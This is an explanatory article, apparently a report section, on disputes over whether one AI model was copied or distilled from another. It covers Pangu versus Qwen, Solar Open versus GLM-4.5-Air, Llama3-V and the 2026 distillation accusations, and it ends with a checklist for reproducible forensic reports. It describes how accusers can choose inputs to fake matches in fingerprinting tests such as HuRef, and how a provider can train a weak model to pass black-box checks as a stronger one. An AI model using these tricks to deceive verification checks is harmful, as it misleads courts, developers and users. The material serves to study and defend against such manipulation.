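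An earlier date doesn't make the inputs a fair test, though. Inputs that mislead nearly every model in January will probably mislead the June model too, and every false claim in the table would have come with a valid, earlier commitment. Registration also doesn't show who trained the model, since anyone can register a public model if its developer hasn't registered it.

Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp. An accuser can therefore fit the inputs to one suspect model already in circulation, which is easier than finding inputs that mislead many models.

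### Checks by the judge

A judge can train several independent models for the same task and run the accuser's inputs through them. Suppose the judge trains five, the threshold is 60 per cent, and the suspect matches on 94 per cent of the inputs. If the five models match on 3 to 9 per cent, the inputs distinguish the suspect from independent models. If they match on 90 to 96 per cent, the inputs are worthless as evidence and the judge should reject the claim.

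This check requires suitable training data and a lot of computing. *False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution*, a slide presentation of the same research by Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, points out that the judge can spread this work over many disputes. An accuser who can bring repeated claims might learn enough about the judge's models to get around them, so each claim should be expensive or the number of claims limited. The check also fails if the accuser fitted the inputs to the suspect alone, because the judge's models won't match on those inputs.

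For most fingerprints, it is better for the judge to generate the test inputs. The owner registers only the source model, and if a dispute arises, the judge derives the inputs from it by a published procedure. For watermarks, the judge has to be involved before every release, because the owner has to train the watermark into the model. Having the judge generate the inputs doesn't work for dataset inference, because the owner can manipulate the training data in advance.

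In principle, the owner of a fingerprint could instead prove cryptographically that they followed the procedure. The inputs come from the source model, which a dishonest owner could manipulate, so the proof would also have to cover that model's training. Liu and colleagues think this would take far too much computation.

Developers can also train their models to resist misleading inputs. In a CIFAR-10 test, this lowered the suspect's matching rate from 94.3 to 32.5 per cent, which is below the halfway threshold for conferrable examples but still above the 29.0 per cent threshold for the backdoor watermark. The model's accuracy also fell from 86.3 to 83.1 per cent, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long. It seems unreasonable to expect innocent developers to accept lower accuracy and longer training to protect themselves from a flawed test.

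### False matches between language models

Fingerprints for language models have the same weakness if the accuser chooses the inputs. Zhang and Zheng examined HuRef, which multiplies weight matrices by the embeddings of selected tokens. By choosing the tokens, they made the independent models Llama2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B look closely related without changing either model. Even the images HuRef produces for people to compare became similar. They also found that REEF, which compares activations, can give severe false positives with some datasets even without deliberate manipulation.

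HuRef's normal rule selects rare tokens from a standard text collection, which leaves an accuser little freedom to choose them. An examiner should therefore reapply the rule instead of accepting the accuser's list. For REEF, the examiner should run the same statements through unrelated models. Methods that read only the weights, such as Zhang and Zheng's, leave the accuser no inputs to choose.

*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) showed that a service provider can also manipulate black-box tests by cheaply training a weak model to pass as a stronger one.

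### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

Honest accusers can be wrong too, and public disputes show which evidence is reliable. On 4 July 2025, a group called HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues on GitHub. The paper accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and then training it further.

The main evidence was that the two models had similar standard-deviation curves, which show how much the attention weights vary within each layer. The correlations between the curves were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the key matrices, 0.939 for the value matrices and 0.973 for the output matrices, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the 12 models in the paper had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

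Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying that it had not started from another company's model and that Pangu was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Using Ascend chips doesn't rule out copying, since a developer can load existing weights onto any suitable hardware.

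A correlation of 0.927 is well above the usual range and justified a closer look, but some pairs within the Qwen family also reached about 0.9. Twelve models form only 66 pairs, and these pairs share models, so they can't establish how often independent models exceed 0.9.

Yoon and colleagues did include useful controls. The most relevant was Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had made by converting the ordinary model Qwen-1.8B into a mixture of experts, as Huawei had allegedly done with Qwen2.5-14B. The curves stayed similar after the conversion. This shows that the method can detect such a derivation, but it doesn't rule out similar curves in unrelated models. The feed-forward curves of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were also similar, which adds some support to the accusation.

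The paper also has careless errors. It gives Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another, and its reference list has the wrong authors for ProFLingo. These errors don't change the correlations, but they are a reason to recompute them.

Other evidence came from outside the weights. zhangxinyue (2025) reported in the news site TMTPost that Huawei's published code contained a 2024 copyright notice of Alibaba's Qwen team. Developers often reuse open-source code, so the notice is not evidence that Huawei also reused Qwen's weights. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists a report that a former employee said Pangu had reused elements of Qwen. Such testimony could be stronger evidence than the correlation if training records supported it.

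HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute. The published evidence doesn't settle whether Huawei used Qwen's weights. Yoon and colleagues had the weights of both models, so comparing matrix products or singular values would have been a much better test than comparing the standard deviations of twelve models.

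### Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the South Korean company Sionic AI, claimed that its competitor Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was one of five teams in a government project to develop Korean models, and one team was about to be eliminated.

Ko compared the gains, the learned multipliers in a model's normalisation layers, and found a cosine similarity of 96.8 per cent, according to KoreaTechDesk. This figure is not conclusive, because gains usually start at 1 and stay positive. Two lists of gains therefore point in roughly the same direction whatever their origin, whereas independent weight matrices have cosine similarities near zero.

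Four gains are enough to show the problem. Suppose one model has 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1, and another has 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1. Their cosine is

4.00 / 4.04 = 0.99

Both lists have a mean of 1. Subtracting it leaves −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 in the first and −0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 in the second. The products of matching entries add up to zero, so the correlation is 0 and the high cosine came entirely from the shared mean.

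Sionic AI later corrected its own analysis in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which adds two controls: INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's independent Phi-3.5-MoE. The table gives the results for each pair at the layer where its cosine similarity was highest.

| Pair | Relation | Cosine of gains | Correlation of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
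| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Derived | About 1 | About 1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | Independent | 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | Independent | 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |

Solar Open's cosine similarity to GLM is no higher than that of Phi, an independent model. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM. The average cosine similarity was 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for layers in different positions. In a derived model of the same depth, each layer should be much more similar to the layer it came from than to the others.

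Upstage had raised similar objections. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, called the match a statistical illusion and said that the gains made up only about 0.0004 per cent of the model, Asia Business Daily reported. That figure is right, since two lists of 4,096 gains in each of 47 layers come to about 385,000 of the model's 100 billion numbers. But a small sample can still be good evidence, and modelDNA also reads only a small part of each model. The accusation had a more serious fault, which was that it didn't include a comparison with unrelated models.

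Upstage also held a public verification session in Seoul. Digital Today reported that the company acknowledged using some open-source code from Hugging Face to run the model and corrected the licence notice. As in the Pangu case, the shared code was not evidence that the weights were shared.

The AI-model plagiarism dispute involving Upstage ended within days with a public apology and technical verification, according to Yoo (2026) in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that South Korea's science minister thanked both chief executives.

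The corrected figures removed the evidence for derivation, but they don't prove independence. A copier can change the gains and adjust the next matrices to compensate. Sionic AI itself concludes that gains alone can't show whether one model was derived from another, and recommends HuRef and REEF.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

In 2024 a small team of students largely agreed with an accusation that their model, Llama3-V, was derived from another model. Llama3-V answers questions about images, and users had noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from a Chinese group that included researchers at Tsinghua University.

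MiniCPM and Llama3-V could both read ancient characters on bamboo slips, and they made similar mistakes. MiniCPM's developers had scanned and labelled the training images themselves and had not published them. Shared public data can explain similar answers to ordinary questions, but not a shared ability that depends on one developer's unpublished data.

Two of Llama3-V's developers apologised, and the team withdrew the model, which Bin Adil and Aamir describe as substantially copied. The admission makes the case a useful positive control for future tests, and such controls are hard to find among disputed models. However, the case doesn't show what score a less obvious copy would get.

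### Accusations of distillation

Most of the 2026 accusations concern distillation, which leaves no link between the two models' weights. In July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had "information" that Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes his further claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. Neither statement includes a measurement that outsiders could repeat.

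In September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six companies, including Moonshot, of systematic distillation. Two days later, the Chinese robotics company JoyIn accused OpenAI of distilling its systems and said it was preparing a lawsuit, according to Wright (2026), in *In the Wild West of AI, Everybody Is Accusing Everybody Else*. In October, reports alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained on answers from GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that these reports relied largely on anonymous sources and statements by American providers, and that no public technical evidence confirmed them.

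The accusers may have better evidence than they have published. A provider's logs can record which accounts sent which questions and what answers they received. Such logs could show that a competitor collected millions of answers, which no comparison of finished models can show. The logs alone would not show that those answers were used to train a particular model, and outsiders can't check them while they remain private. Providers could let an independent examiner inspect them without publishing customers' data.

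Suppose somebody published a test in which K3's answers closely resembled Fable's. Several explanations would remain:

- Moonshot trained K3 on answers that it had collected from Fable.
- K3 learned from public web pages that contained Fable's answers.
- Both models learned from the same texts or from a third model.
- Anthropic's model learned from one of Moonshot's.
- The service didn't use K3 at all and passed the questions to Anthropic.

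The last possibility is plausible. Wright reports that Anthropic accused Moonshot of letting customers believe that answers came from Kimi when Claude had written them. If so, a black-box test of Moonshot's service could correctly identify Claude without providing any evidence about how Moonshot trained Kimi. Because K3's weights are public, an examiner can rule this out by running the model on separate hardware.

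An examiner could test the second explanation by looking for the answers in public text, and the third by including other candidate teachers in the comparison. The order of release helps test the fourth, but earlier versions of each model may have influenced later versions of the other. Measuring how a model has changed since an earlier version is more useful here than measuring similarity alone, but it still produces too many errors on the yes-or-no question to support a serious accusation.

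### Weights in court

Courts have rarely had to compare the weights of two models. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court decided *Douyin v. Yiruike*, a dispute over two video effects that redraw a person as a comic character. The court found that the models behind the effects had largely the same structure and parameters, and treated the copying as unfair competition.

Such a close match is the easiest kind of weight evidence for a court to use, because the choice of threshold hardly matters when two files share nearly all their numbers. Evidence like the Pangu correlation is harder to use, because its value depends on how often independent models match as closely. A court would need an expert who doesn't work for either side to establish that rate, and *Douyin v. Yiruike* gives little guidance on how strong a partial match should be.

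### A report that others can rerun

An examiner who intends to publish an accusation should give readers enough information to find its mistakes. Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA with this in mind, after a dispute over Pangu in which people argued about a bare 0.927. A good report would do the following:

1. Name the claim: that the models are related, that the source came first, or that the use was unlawful. Give separate evidence for each.
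2. Identify the exact files by their SHA-256 codes and say where they came from. For an online service, give the dates, settings and full replies.
3. Publish any earlier commitment and its date, and list everything it covers.
4. Explain how the test inputs were chosen and by whom. Include discarded inputs, random seeds and the code that produced the rest.
5. State which weights or layers the comparison used, what share of the model they make up, and why they should distinguish derived models from independent ones.
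6. Show scores for known derived models and for independent ones. The independent models should include some with the same architecture and similar training data, and, if possible, some from the same developer.
7. Fix the threshold before testing the suspect, and report how many models, layers and methods the examiner tried.
8. Use an exact test, such as the permutation test of Zhu and colleagues, where its conditions hold. Otherwise, say how many independent models the estimated false positive rate comes from.
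9. Add a second method that fails under different changes to the model, and publish the results even if the methods disagree.
10. Provide the code, software versions and intermediate results, so that a neutral examiner can repeat the analysis without help from either side.
11. Describe a match as evidence of derivation and not as proof of theft. modelDNA's wording is "weights are statistically consistent with derivation from X". A missing parent label on a model's page isn't a false statement by its developer.
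12. Ask the suspect's developer for a response and for training records before publication, and keep the original report available alongside any correction.
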